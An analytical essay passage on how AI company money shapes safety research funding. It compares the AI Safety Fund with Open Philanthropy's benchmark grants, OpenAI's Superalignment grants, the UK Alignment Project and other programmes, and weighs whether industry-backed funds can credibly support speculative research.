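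Government demand is hard to separate from the companies' interests, though. The companies intended their commitments to last only until regulations on the same subjects came into force. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which the White House published when more companies signed up that September, called the commitments a bridge to government action and said that an executive order was on the way. A company with working tests could hope to influence the rules that followed. The companies may therefore have paid for tests because governments had made them valuable. But the demand would have existed without the companies' money, so the imaginary philanthropic fund would have faced it too.

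The philanthropists' agreement also counts against a purely commercial explanation, since the two foundations had no AI models to sell. But they may have joined a plan the companies had already drawn up. While Meridian was still in charge, the Fund's web page described its mission as "aligned with the mandate of the Frontier Model Forum", a body in which the philanthropists have no vote. The two individuals also had ties to the industry, since Jaan Tallinn had led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and Eric Schmidt had taken part in it.

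### Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks

The closest match to the imaginary fund was announced 16 days after the AI Safety Fund. In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Cotra (2023) wrote that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) wanted to fund benchmarks for AI agents built from language models. It expected to give each project $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years. By July 2024 it had awarded $25 million, about twice the Fund's entire budget.

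Open Philanthropy reasoned that present models were the best available evidence about later ones. Some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at virtually every task within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few sectors. Existing benchmarks couldn't settle the dispute because they mostly consisted of short, self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted some tasks that would take a human expert several hours or more. Depending on how well agents scored, the results would give sceptics a reason to worry or reassure people who feared an imminent catastrophe.

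Coefficient Giving also chose to fund tests of current models, though it has more money than the Fund, no contributions from AI companies and a strong interest in distant risks. It was still asking for tests in February 2025, when it opened the call now published as *Capability evaluations are not on track*. This is the strongest evidence that the Fund could have chosen the same focus without company money.

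But the two funders wanted different tests. Open Philanthropy's call excluded sets of questions for chatbots, so the Virology Capabilities Test wouldn't have qualified. It also excluded tests of whether agents still refuse harmful requests when someone tries to trick them, which are common in red-teaming. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how soon agents might replace workers, speed up research or cause large-scale destruction. The Fund concentrated on particular dangers, and none of its calls covered agents replacing workers.

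Open Philanthropy's second call, on the real-world effects of language models, invited controlled trials, opinion polls and expert forecasts. According to Coefficient Giving, it closed after only $2 million in grants. Strauss and colleagues blamed commercial incentives, among other things, for the shortage of research on how people use AI products. But Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, spent over twelve times as much on benchmarks as on the broader subject of real-world effects, though it may simply have received fewer good proposals.

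Open Philanthropy had other AI programmes, so one call for proposals doesn't represent all its grantmaking. It could keep this call narrow, whereas the Fund had only two grant rounds. Open Philanthropy also wasn't completely separate from the industry, because its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic in the same funding round as Tallinn and Schmidt.

Open Philanthropy's grants also show that a test can benefit AI companies no matter who pays for it. It considered the argument that benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, but decided that the benefits were greater. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, a critic made a related complaint about a $1,045,620 grant to a software-engineering benchmark project at Princeton whose leader was also developing agents. If philanthropists also pay for work that helps AI companies, the Fund's support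 for tests that help them is weak evidence that the companies' interests determined what it pays for.

### The companies' own safety research

The Fund's work can also be compared with the companies' own research. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The table compares their counts with the Fund's calls and known grants. *Control* means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is working against its developers.

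| Subject | Company papers | Place in the Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback | 31 | Scalable oversight, a topic in the agent call |
| Interpretability | 19 | Not a listed topic |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Tamper resistance in the biosecurity call; FAR.AI's grant |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | The main subject |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Possibly the agent call's tests of unexpected behaviour |
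| Honesty | 3 | Work on deceptive behaviour in the first round |
| Safety by design | 2 | None known |
| Unlearning | 2 | A topic in the biosecurity call |
| Models trained to misbehave for study | 1 | None known |
| Safety of interacting agents | 0 | Two second-round grants |
| Control | 0 | Probably Apollo Research's grant |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers and evaluations for nine, so the Fund would have paid mostly for the first two if the companies had wanted it to extend their own research. The companies may have kept the work that improves their products and paid outsiders for tests, which are more credible when outsiders run them. The counts fit that explanation, but a public-spirited funder might have made a similar choice, because Delaney and colleagues advise other funders not to duplicate what the companies already do.

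The counts also leave out a lot. Companies publish many test results in model cards, which Delaney and colleagues didn't count as papers, so the count of nine understates how much testing companies do. The study didn't cover Microsoft, which also backs the Fund, and its search missed research on interacting agents that Google DeepMind had published.

Even so, the three second-round projects whose results could carry over to later systems all seem to be on subjects where the study found no company papers. Delaney and colleagues predicted that research on interacting agents, models trained to misbehave, and safety by design would progress slowly without outside money. The Fund paid for work on the first, but none of the known grants appears to cover the other two. It therefore did more than subsidise the companies' existing programmes, but it does not seem to have funded the most speculative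 work.

A later count suggests that university researchers have similar preferences. Strauss and colleagues used AI models to classify testing papers and found that only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems in use. The share was roughly the same for companies and universities. The AI models couldn't classify many of the papers, so these percentages are rough.

The whole field has also moved towards experiments on language models. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the theory of agents fell from 17.6% of the safety papers to 0.6%.

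That fall happened because other safety research grew enormously. The conferences accepted very few safety papers in 2020, and Silva's totals imply that about six of them were on the theory of agents, compared with seven or eight in 2025. These conferences may also be a poor place to look for theorists, who often publish elsewhere.

Even a philanthropic fund that wanted to support this theory in 2023 would have had few people to choose from. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the theory's main centres, has since moved away from it because it doubted that the work would produce significant results in time, according to Delaney and colleagues. The institute wasn't trying to sell a model, and a funder could avoid speculative theory because of the same doubts, without any influence from company money. Company jobs and grants may still have helped to draw other researchers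 towards language models.

### The choice of subject

A fund that served the companies' interests should have welcomed long-term work that might help them, such as interpretability. The companies study interpretability heavily and named it in both the White House pledge and the Forum's founding statement, but it isn't among the 15 topics in the Fund's calls. Ordinary impatience explains this omission better than the companies' interests do, unless they left interpretability out because they were already studying it themselves.

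A fund that served its company backers would probably also avoid quick work that might embarrass them. The record on this is mixed. The Fund paid for tests that let anyone rank the companies' models by dangerous knowledge, and for FAR.AI's study of the gap between models' safety and their attackers. But none of the known grants pays for checking whether a company has kept its published safety promises.

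The evidence suggests that company backing reinforced the focus on testing but wasn't necessary for it. The companies were probably the first to propose the focus, and they had good reasons to want it. But Open Philanthropy chose a similar focus without them, at a time when governments were asking for tests. Company money better explains which tests the Fund chose, particularly the lack of audits, than why it paid for tests at all. Drafts of the launch announcement and the companies' correspondence with the philanthropists between July and October 2023 would show who proposed the focus and whether anyone asked for a broader one.

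### The deployed-model rule

The pledge may partly explain why the Fund limited its grants to deployed models. In the fourth commitment, the companies accepted that weaknesses might remain after thorough red-teaming, and the public summary refers to problems that persist after release. Outsiders looking for such problems will naturally study released models.

A simpler explanation is that outsiders rarely get to use a model before its release. A philanthropic fund would have had the same problem, so the rule is weak evidence about the effect of the companies' money.

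The April 2024 notice made access to models a condition of funding instead of offering to arrange it. That condition reflects the companies' control over their models more than their money. The companies had listed "independent research access" among the Forum's research areas in July 2023, and a fund backed by four developers was unusually well placed to arrange some.

Lack of access can't explain why the Fund also excluded theory and work on small open models, because neither requires a company's permission. The Fund may have wanted results that applied directly to the models people were using, or the companies may have had no use for anything else. The drafts of the April notice, any requests for early access, and the companies' replies would help decide between these explanations.

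### The one-year limit

There is little sign that company backing caused the one-year limit. Any funder with a fixed sum and an outside administrator might have set the same limit. Open Philanthropy, with far more money, set a limit of two years, which is still too short for most speculative research.

The fixed sum is a weaker excuse than it seems, because the companies said in OpenAI's copy of the launch announcement that they expected further contributions from other partners. But if those never arrived, the administrator would have had a good reason to avoid long-term commitments by the time it wrote the calls in late 2024.

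The companies had some reason to hurry, since governments would give them more credit for tests that were ready before new rules were. But the pledge sets no deadline for research. The agreement between the backers and Meridian might set one, such as a date by which Meridian had to spend the money.

### The findings of the studies

No public evidence suggests that the companies changed any study's findings. The Virology Capabilities Test produced results that a nervous sponsor might not have wanted published. Other developers have since run the test on their own models, and they could have noticed if SecureBio had made it misleadingly easy or hard. Fewer people have been able to check Nemesys Insights' prompts.

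This is only partly reassuring, because two well-documented projects out of 23 can't show what happened to the rest. Pressure on researchers would most likely show up as a delayed or unpublished paper. The signed grant agreements would show whether the backers could review or delay a publication, and any comments they sent on drafts would show how they used that power. A list of all 12 first-round projects and what each one published would also help identify missing papers.

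## When AI companies have paid for longer-term research

Fifty days after the Fund's launch, OpenAI announced a second grant programme of about the same size for research on AI systems that nobody had built yet. Three of the four companies behind the Fund have since put money into a larger programme that supports mathematics and economic theory. AI companies can therefore fund longer-term research, but it's less clear what made these programmes different from the Fund.

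### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner helped organise a $10 million programme of grants for outside research on the same problem. According to For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, he announced the programme on 14 December 2023 and thanked Eric Schmidt, who was also backing the Fund, for his support.

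OpenAI's launch notice, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, lists three main subjects. One is *weak-to-strong generalisation*, or how a capable model behaves after a weaker supervisor has trained it. People will be the weak supervisors of future systems, but researchers can simulate this now by having a small model supervise a large one. The other two are scalable oversight and interpretability, including a possible lie detector for AI. Evaluations, the Fund's main subject, appear last in a list of other possible topics.

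OpenAI was therefore willing to pay outsiders for interpretability research, which the Fund's calls left out. The company may have intended the Fund to pay for tests and OpenAI's own grants to pay for longer-term work. If so, anyone who looks only at the Fund will misjudge what OpenAI wanted.

University labs, non-profits and individuals could ask OpenAI for $100,000 to $2 million, and they didn't need any experience in alignment. The $2 million limit was more than three times the highest the Fund later set. OpenAI promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline, whereas the Fund's second-round applicants waited about ten months. The notice gives no standard length for these grants. OpenAI also offered graduate students a $150,000 fellowship for "one year in the first instance", with half the money for living costs and half for computing and research.

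OpenAI asked grantees only for a short email every quarter and public results at the end. But it chose the subjects itself and apparently the grantees too, since the notice doesn't mention an outside administrator or an independent panel.

The subjects OpenAI named for these grants mostly suit experiments on existing models rather than the most speculative kind of research. The time horizon was one or two model generations. On the programme's page, OpenAI called the control of much smarter systems "a solvable machine learning problem". A theorist of idealised agents could have applied under "other research directions", but might have struggled to persuade a team that expected to solve the problem with machine learning.

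### Where the money went

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists 14 payments labelled "Superalignment Research Grant", totalling $4,927,000. The University of California, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon University received $950,000 each, Stanford $524,000 and Harvard $518,000. The smallest payment, $102,000, went to the University of Michigan, which also received one of $170,000. The average payment was about $352,000, close to the average grant in the Fund's first round.

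The return lists no project titles, so the call is a better guide to the research than the list of recipients. Two payments, to Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania, were for exactly $150,000 each and may have been student fellowships that OpenAI paid through the universities.

OpenAI and Schmidt didn't publish how they divided the $10 million. A commenter replying to Yadav on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, but gave no source. The 14 payments add up to just under half, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI could also have paid the rest through its business or in another year.

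Even the $4.9 million may not all have come from OpenAI. Its nonprofit received about $5 million in contributions in 2023, the year of the launch, and less than $5,000 in 2024. Its tax return doesn't list the donors. If Schmidt was one of them, some of the grant money the nonprofit paid out came from him.

The same return confirms the $1 million gift to the Fund that AllMind reported. In 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit paid almost five times as much for research on supervising future systems as it gave to the Fund. Superalignment grants made up nearly two-thirds of its giving that year. This is strong evidence against the idea that an AI company will pay outsiders only to test its current products, though uncertainty about Schmidt's share weakens it somewhat.

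### What happened when the team closed

Applications closed on 18 February 2024, so OpenAI should have made its decisions by mid-March. In May, the Superalignment team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI then said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research, a change that had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

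OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company then had. But about half a dozen people who knew the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received that much and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The launch notice for the grants credits 18 people, at least four of whom had left OpenAI by late August. Fortune (2024) reported that Aschenbrenner left before Sutskever and Leike, and another Fortune report (2024) included Collin Burns among those who left later.

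The closure evidently didn't stop the grants, since the 2024 return lists the payments. Money that reached a university was safer than the computing power OpenAI had promised its own staff. But grantees had also expected office hours and an online discussion group with OpenAI's researchers, some of whom had left. OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship if it went well, but there is no public sign of a second round of either the fellowship or the grants.

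OpenAI's newer programme for outside researchers, the Safety Fellowship, is much shorter. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and fellows must produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. Less than five months is enough for a well-defined experiment, but a student who spent 2024 on weak-to-strong generalisation and wanted three more years would need a different funder.

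### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, were among the first backers, along with government agencies and philanthropies that included Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total rose to £27 million. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift, that is about $36 million, or three times the size of the Fund.

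The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged them all on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the ability of the team, and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. It helped these applicants improve their plans, budgets and explanations of how the research would eventually be useful. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals, and 60 received funding.

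Theoretical projects got through here, even though feasibility and actionability resemble the criteria in the Fund's calls that seemed likely to count against theory. One reason may be that the institute had asked for work in fields such as mathematics and learning theory (the study of what a machine can learn from a given amount of data). The help between the two stages may also have mattered, because a mathematician who can't explain what a theorem is for may be able to after a few conversations with someone who works on AI safety.

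The announcement doesn't give the length of the grants. Projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million, and the low end would cover one theorist's salary for about a year.

#### What the companies give and decide

OpenAI is giving about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. The UK AI Security Institute's website for the fund lists the other company backers but doesn't give their amounts or separate cash from computing credits. Grantees can get access to computing, and AWS is an obvious possible source.

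Neither the institute nor OpenAI mentions companies voting on grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money doesn't influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more of the projects that had already passed review. That is easy to believe because OpenAI joined late, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic or AWS had a say in the original plan.

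Companies might also have some influence through the fund's seven expert advisers, who guide its direction and research focus. OpenAI's tax return lists one of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, as a director. Another, whom the fund's website lists as still to be confirmed, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. But most of the advisers come from universities or non-profits, and the published description doesn't give them the power to choose grantees.

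A more direct potential conflict involves an adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, rather than the companies. LawZero, a non-profit he founded, received one of the grants. He may have played no part in that decision, since the institute used separate reviewers, but the case shows that removing company staff from the process wouldn't remove every conflict of interest.

#### Three of the projects

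LawZero is designing Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe because of how it is built. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should assess claims without pursuing goals of its own. Without goals, it would have less reason to deceive anyone. The system also tracks where its information came from, to help it tell facts from opinions.

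The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. They are using mechanism design and information design, branches of economics that study how to choose rules, or what to reveal to whom, so that self-interested participants behave in a desired way. They are also studying "memory design", which relies on a developer's ability to make an AI system forget something on purpose, whereas economists can't normally assume that the people in their models can be made to forget.

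Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on how models are trained. Training adjusts a model's numbers until it performs well, but many different settings of those numbers work well, and it is hard to predict which one training will reach. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, is supposed to reach different settings with known probabilities. If it works on large models, developers might be able to steer training away from settings that make a model behave badly.

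The Stanford project could also help companies soon, because the team will test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. The other two are further from current products. None of the three fits easily under the Fund's rules for research on agents, which required projects to focus on frontier models and apply directly to them.

#### OpenAI's case for outside theory

OpenAI's explanation of its gift is hard to reconcile with the Fund's rules. OpenAI says that companies are best placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, which independent researchers often struggle to get. It says outsiders should be free to explore conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans.

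The explanation is consistent with the rules, since outsiders can test a released model without special access. OpenAI may also have changed its mind between 2023 and 2026. Still, the reasons it gave would have justified a theoretical programme within the Fund.

OpenAI's gift is weaker evidence about what the company would fund if it designed a programme itself. By February 2026, the institute had picked the subjects, attracted the applicants and reviewed their proposals, so OpenAI was agreeing to pay for speculative research that other people had chosen.

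### Two programmes from 2026

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a funding call worth up to $10 million on 11 June. It will support research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents from different organisations interact, for example by trading with one another. Google DeepMind's partners are Google's charitable arm Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, the non-profit Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. They haven't published what each is contributing.

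Google DeepMind has more influence here than OpenAI has over the Alignment Project. The full call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists three papers that inspired it. One is Google DeepMind's own, which argues that very capable AI might first appear as a network of less capable systems. The backers also consider applications jointly, and whichever one funds a project can add its own conditions.

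One selection criterion, "philanthropic fit", gives longer-term work a better chance. Applicants have to show that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem because of some failure of markets, coordination or incentives. A tool that Google would obviously build for itself should score badly on this criterion, though it might have scored well on the Fund's criterion of practical applicability.

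The call's four priorities include both near-term work, such as building test environments for groups of agents, and longer-term work, such as understanding how new abilities emerge in a network. Projects can last one or two years and cost up to $1 million. But Schmidt Sciences, which runs the process, normally pays for longer projects one year at a time and doesn't guarantee the next year's money. The deadline was 8 August 2026, with awards due in the autumn, so for now the call is evidence only of what the backers want to fund.

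The OpenAI Foundation has far more money but has said less about how it will spend it on safety research. It paid the Superalignment grants before it was renamed in October 2025. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor, its chair, expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across medicine, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience".

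AI resilience includes work on children, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. The work on model safety covers independent testing, industry standards and "foundational research" that would help prevent safety problems or detect them early. Foundational research could include a mathematical theory or a better benchmark. Taylor doesn't name any alignment grants. The Foundation had already announced $100 million for life sciences when Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* introduced the programme he leads. The Foundation could easily afford the world's largest programme of speculative safety research, but it hasn't promised one.

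### Which terms go with a longer horizon

The table compares the three programmes that have published calls or grants with the Fund.

| | AI Safety Fund | Superalignment Fast Grants | Alignment Project | Multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | About $12 million | $10 million | £27 million | Up to $10 million |
| Company share | Unknown, but at least $1 million | Unknown | At least £5.6 million | Unknown |
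| Who chose the subjects | Companies and philanthropists at the launch, then the administrator | OpenAI | The UK AI Security Institute, with advisers | The backers together |
| Who chooses grantees | Meridian, then the Forum | Apparently OpenAI | The institute, using outside reviewers | The backers together |
| Length of grants | Up to one year in the second round | One year for fellowships; no standard length given for others | Not given in the announcement | One or two years |
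| Progress | 23 grants; some money left | At least $4.9 million paid; no known second round | 60 grants; second round planned for summer 2026 | Awards due in autumn 2026 |

The Fund was large enough to support longer-term work, since the Superalignment grants did so with a slightly smaller budget. Schmidt's involvement can't explain the difference, because he or his organisation backed all four programmes. The published grant lengths don't explain much either, because OpenAI offered students one year to work on systems that it thought might be ten years away.

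Independence from companies only partly explains why some funders support longer-term research. The Alignment Project, which a government body runs, funds the work furthest from current products. But OpenAI had more control over the Superalignment grants than any company is known to have had over the Fund under Meridian, and it still chose a longer time horizon.

The two programmes that companies helped design are close to research those companies were already doing. OpenAI had a Superalignment team, and Google DeepMind had published on networks of agents. One would expect this if companies are willing to wait for results that might help them. The Alignment Project, which companies gave money to but someone else ran, supports a wider range of ideas, including some that were on no company's own agenda as far as anyone knows.

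The organisers of all three began with a problem about future systems and didn't require researchers to study frontier models, whereas the Fund's backers began with tests of existing ones. This suggests that the decisive choice comes early, when the backers write down what the money is for, and that rules on the length of grants matter less. The point may sound circular, since a funder that asks for longer-term research is likely to get it.

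Four programmes can't prove any of this. They began at different times, and by 2025 funders had more alignment researchers to choose from and stronger models to worry about. These three were also included because they looked like exceptions, so they show that company money can support longer-term research, but not how often it does. Companies may have turned down many similar proposals that nobody outside them heard about.

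None of the three programs has yet shown that it will support the same research for long. Only the Superalignment grants are old enough that their first grantees would have needed a second grant, and OpenAI closed the team behind the grants five months after launching them. BP, by contrast, committed to funding the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative for ten years.

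## Whether industry-backed funds can credibly support speculative research

A company can sincerely promise to pay for speculative research and still stop two years later. Credibility therefore depends both on whether the money will keep going to work of no use to the sponsor and on whether outsiders have good reason to believe that it will.

A company might intend to support a group of theorists for a decade, but if it hasn't committed in writing, a mathematician choosing between that group and a permanent job can't rely on that support. Conversely, a sponsor can win people's trust with an impressive launch and then lose interest.

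### The case for doubt

A sceptic could argue from three premises:

1. AI companies gain most from research that pays off soon.
2. A sponsor that can stop paying can steer researchers without giving them orders.
3. Outsiders can't easily tell a long bet that failed from one that the sponsor never took seriously.

If these claims are all true, a company's promise to fund speculative research should carry little weight by itself. This doesn't mean anyone is lying, and it leaves open what a company could add to make its promise believable.

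### What companies gain by waiting

The best reply to the claim about near-term gains is that AI companies expect to build much stronger systems soon. When OpenAI launched its Superalignment grants in December 2023, it believed that superintelligence could arrive within ten years. For such a company, research on controlling superintelligence is early safety work on a future product.

Private investors have also been willing to wait. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 "neolabs", new companies that put research first. They raised a combined $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has reportedly raised $8 billion and says a safe superintelligence will be its only product.

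But those investors own part of whatever the labs produce, whereas a company that pays a university mathematician for a theorem gets a published result that its competitors can read the same day. Expecting stronger systems also gives a company little reason to pay for results that would count against its own methods, such as a proof that no version of its training process can be safe.

A company's reasons can also change when its leaders do. After Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories of how to make future ones safe. OpenAI had launched the Superalignment grants only five months earlier. By February 2026 it was again funding theoretical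 research outside the company, through the Alignment Project. The OpenAI Foundation, however, describes its AI resilience programme as support for "practical technical solutions".

So the premise is too strong. Companies can have good reasons to fund long-horizon research that might help them, but those reasons don't apply to research that would never help them.

### The power to stop paying

The Superalignment team's computing budget shows how a sponsor can influence research without giving orders. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured, "over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether this meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

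OpenAI reassessed computing budgets every quarter and kept the team short of computing power. According to one source, this held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Any funder can stop paying, though, including a government. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said that applications for the Alignment Project's next round would open that summer, and its *Our priority research areas* gave the same timing in March. By August, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It had awarded the whole announced budget, over £27 million, in the first round.

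Unlike with other funders, researchers can guess what would please a company. If they hope for a renewal and think the company wants something usable soon, they may shift their work towards that without being asked. The power to stop paying is therefore most worrying when the sponsor has a product to sell. The sponsor loses that power once it has handed over the money, and OpenAI's closure of the Superalignment team evidently didn't stop its grants to universities.

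### Failed bets and token ones

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fund sincerely backs 20 projects, each with a 2% chance of success. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.98^20, or about 67%. A fund that chose 20 hopeless projects for show would be certain to see all 20 fail.

An outsider might start out thinking that a fund is equally likely to be sincere or token. After seeing 20 of its projects fail, the outsider should raise the probability that it is token from 50% to only 60%. It would take about 150 failures in a row to make the fund 20 times as likely to be token as sincere. The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project together have supported fewer projects than that.

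Counting successes isn't enough to judge speculative research, but outsiders can also read the work. A specialist looking at a failed attempt can often tell whether the researcher tried the obvious approaches, proved the easy cases and explained where the argument broke down. The sceptic is right that people who see only a list of grants and no results can't make this judgement. Funders can help them by publishing more.

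### Conditions that would answer the argument

A company could answer doubts about its promise to support speculative research by giving up control over what the fund supports. To limit the pressure for near-term results, people without company ties should choose the research topics, and companies should have no vote on individual grants.

A company can give up one of these powers and keep some of the other. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each committed $5 million to help mathematicians adapt to AI, with Anthropic's share including computing and access to its models. They left the awards to the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science. But the programme's purposes include helping mathematicians understand and build on results produced by AI, including OpenAI's own, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians*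 (2026). The companies don't choose who gets the money, but they still have an interest in the subject. (The programme is for mathematics, not AI safety.)

A sponsor should commit the money in advance and let grants run for several years, so that it has less power to stop paying. The money also has to reach researchers in time. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, grantees receive payment monthly in arrears, after reporting on their milestones, and get money in advance only in exceptional cases. A large university can easily wait a month for the money to cover a salary, but a theorist working alone may not be able to.

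Independent funders put conditions on long grants too. Foresight Institute's *Security Technologies for AI-Relevant Systems* offers money for multi-year projects, but may pay it in instalments that depend on progress. This is reasonable for speculative work if a serious attempt counts as progress, even without a result by a certain date.

Researchers also need the freedom to publish without the sponsor's permission. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not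 to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A grant agreement could give a sponsor a similar right, and a researcher would have to take it into account even if the sponsor never used it.

A fund should accept honest failure and publish its records to help outsiders distinguish serious grants that failed from token ones. The records should list each grant's purpose, size, length and results, including when there were none, and who chose it. Accepting failure will attract some applicants who want a salary but have no real plan, and the records also help specialists notice them.

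A company could meet all these conditions purely for publicity, but its motive wouldn't matter much because it could no longer redirect the money.

### How the programmes score

The table applies the conditions to the Fund before and after the Forum took over in June 2025, and to four other programmes that use company money. The newest comes from Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. Researchers can spend the credits only on Tinker, the company's service for customising models.

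"Unclear" means that the published terms don't settle the question.

| Programme | Money in advance | Outsiders set subjects | Outsiders choose grantees | Multi-year terms | Freedom to publish | Acceptance of failure | Public records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund to June 2025 | Probably | Partly | Unclear | No | Partly | Unclear | Partly |
| AI Safety Fund since June 2025 | Partly | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly |
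| Superalignment Fast Grants | Partly | No | No | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Partly |
| Alignment Project | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly |
| Google DeepMind's multi-agent call | Partly | No | No | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Too early |
| Thinking Machines credits | Credits only | Partly | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Too early |

The Alignment Project comes out best, but companies may have had more influence over its grants than OpenAI's assurance about its own gift suggests. The first round's guidance allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already among the funders, so they could have scored applications. It isn't publicly known whether they did, or how much such scores counted.

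The handover to the Forum made the Fund less credible on who controls its money and grants. Restoring an independent administrator would help, but it wouldn't be enough for speculative research, because Meridian's calls for proposals also limited projects to one year.

The Fund's records are incomplete. In an April 2024 notice on the Frontier Model Forum's website, Meridian promised to name the first-round grantees on the Fund's own site that July and to publish their research outcomes there. The Forum's later annual report names only two of the twelve grantees.

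None of the programmes has clearly said what happens to a researcher whose honest attempt fails. UK AISI checks each final report against the project's agreed outcomes, which could be a problem for a theorist who agreed to prove something that turned out to be false. The institute may well be lenient in practice, but a researcher deciding whether to apply cannot know that.

### Leaving theory to independent donors

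Perhaps company-backed funds shouldn't try to meet these conditions. Companies control access to their models, know which tests they need and can use the results. Theoretical research needs patient funding more than access to models, so it may suit donors who have no product to sell.

One such donor, Coefficient Giving, has given $160 million to Resolution, a research organisation formerly known as Sequent. That is 13 times the Fund's whole budget if the budget is $12 million, or 16 times if it is $10 million; the Forum has given both figures. Resolution is hiring theorists as well as experimental researchers and engineers, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. A few theory grants from the Fund would add little to this.

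The Fund's grants are small compared with the total funding some of its grantees receive. FAR.AI, a second-round grantee, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The Fund's average second-round grant would be less than 2% of that total. FAR.AI's main supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

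OpenAI agrees with part of the objection, saying that AI companies have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of research. That is a good reason for them not to do such research themselves, but they could still pay for it.

If company-backed funds pay only for tests, they may also draw researchers away from theory. Suppose a young mathematician can get $500,000 to build a benchmark but would have to find a sympathetic philanthropist to fund work on a theorem. Some people in that position will build the benchmark. Tinker credits could have a similar but smaller effect, since they are useful for training models and nearly worthless for pen-and-paper work.

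There is little evidence that this has happened. In Silva's count of conference papers, papers on the theory of agents shrank as a share of safety research, but their number hardly changed. Newcomers mostly chose other subjects, and the count doesn't show why.

The 800 or more applications to the Alignment Project suggest that many researchers would consider theory if somebody paid for it. But many of the applications were probably for experiments, and some of the theorists would have done the work anyway. A better test would be to count how many of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants later moved into subjects that companies were funding.

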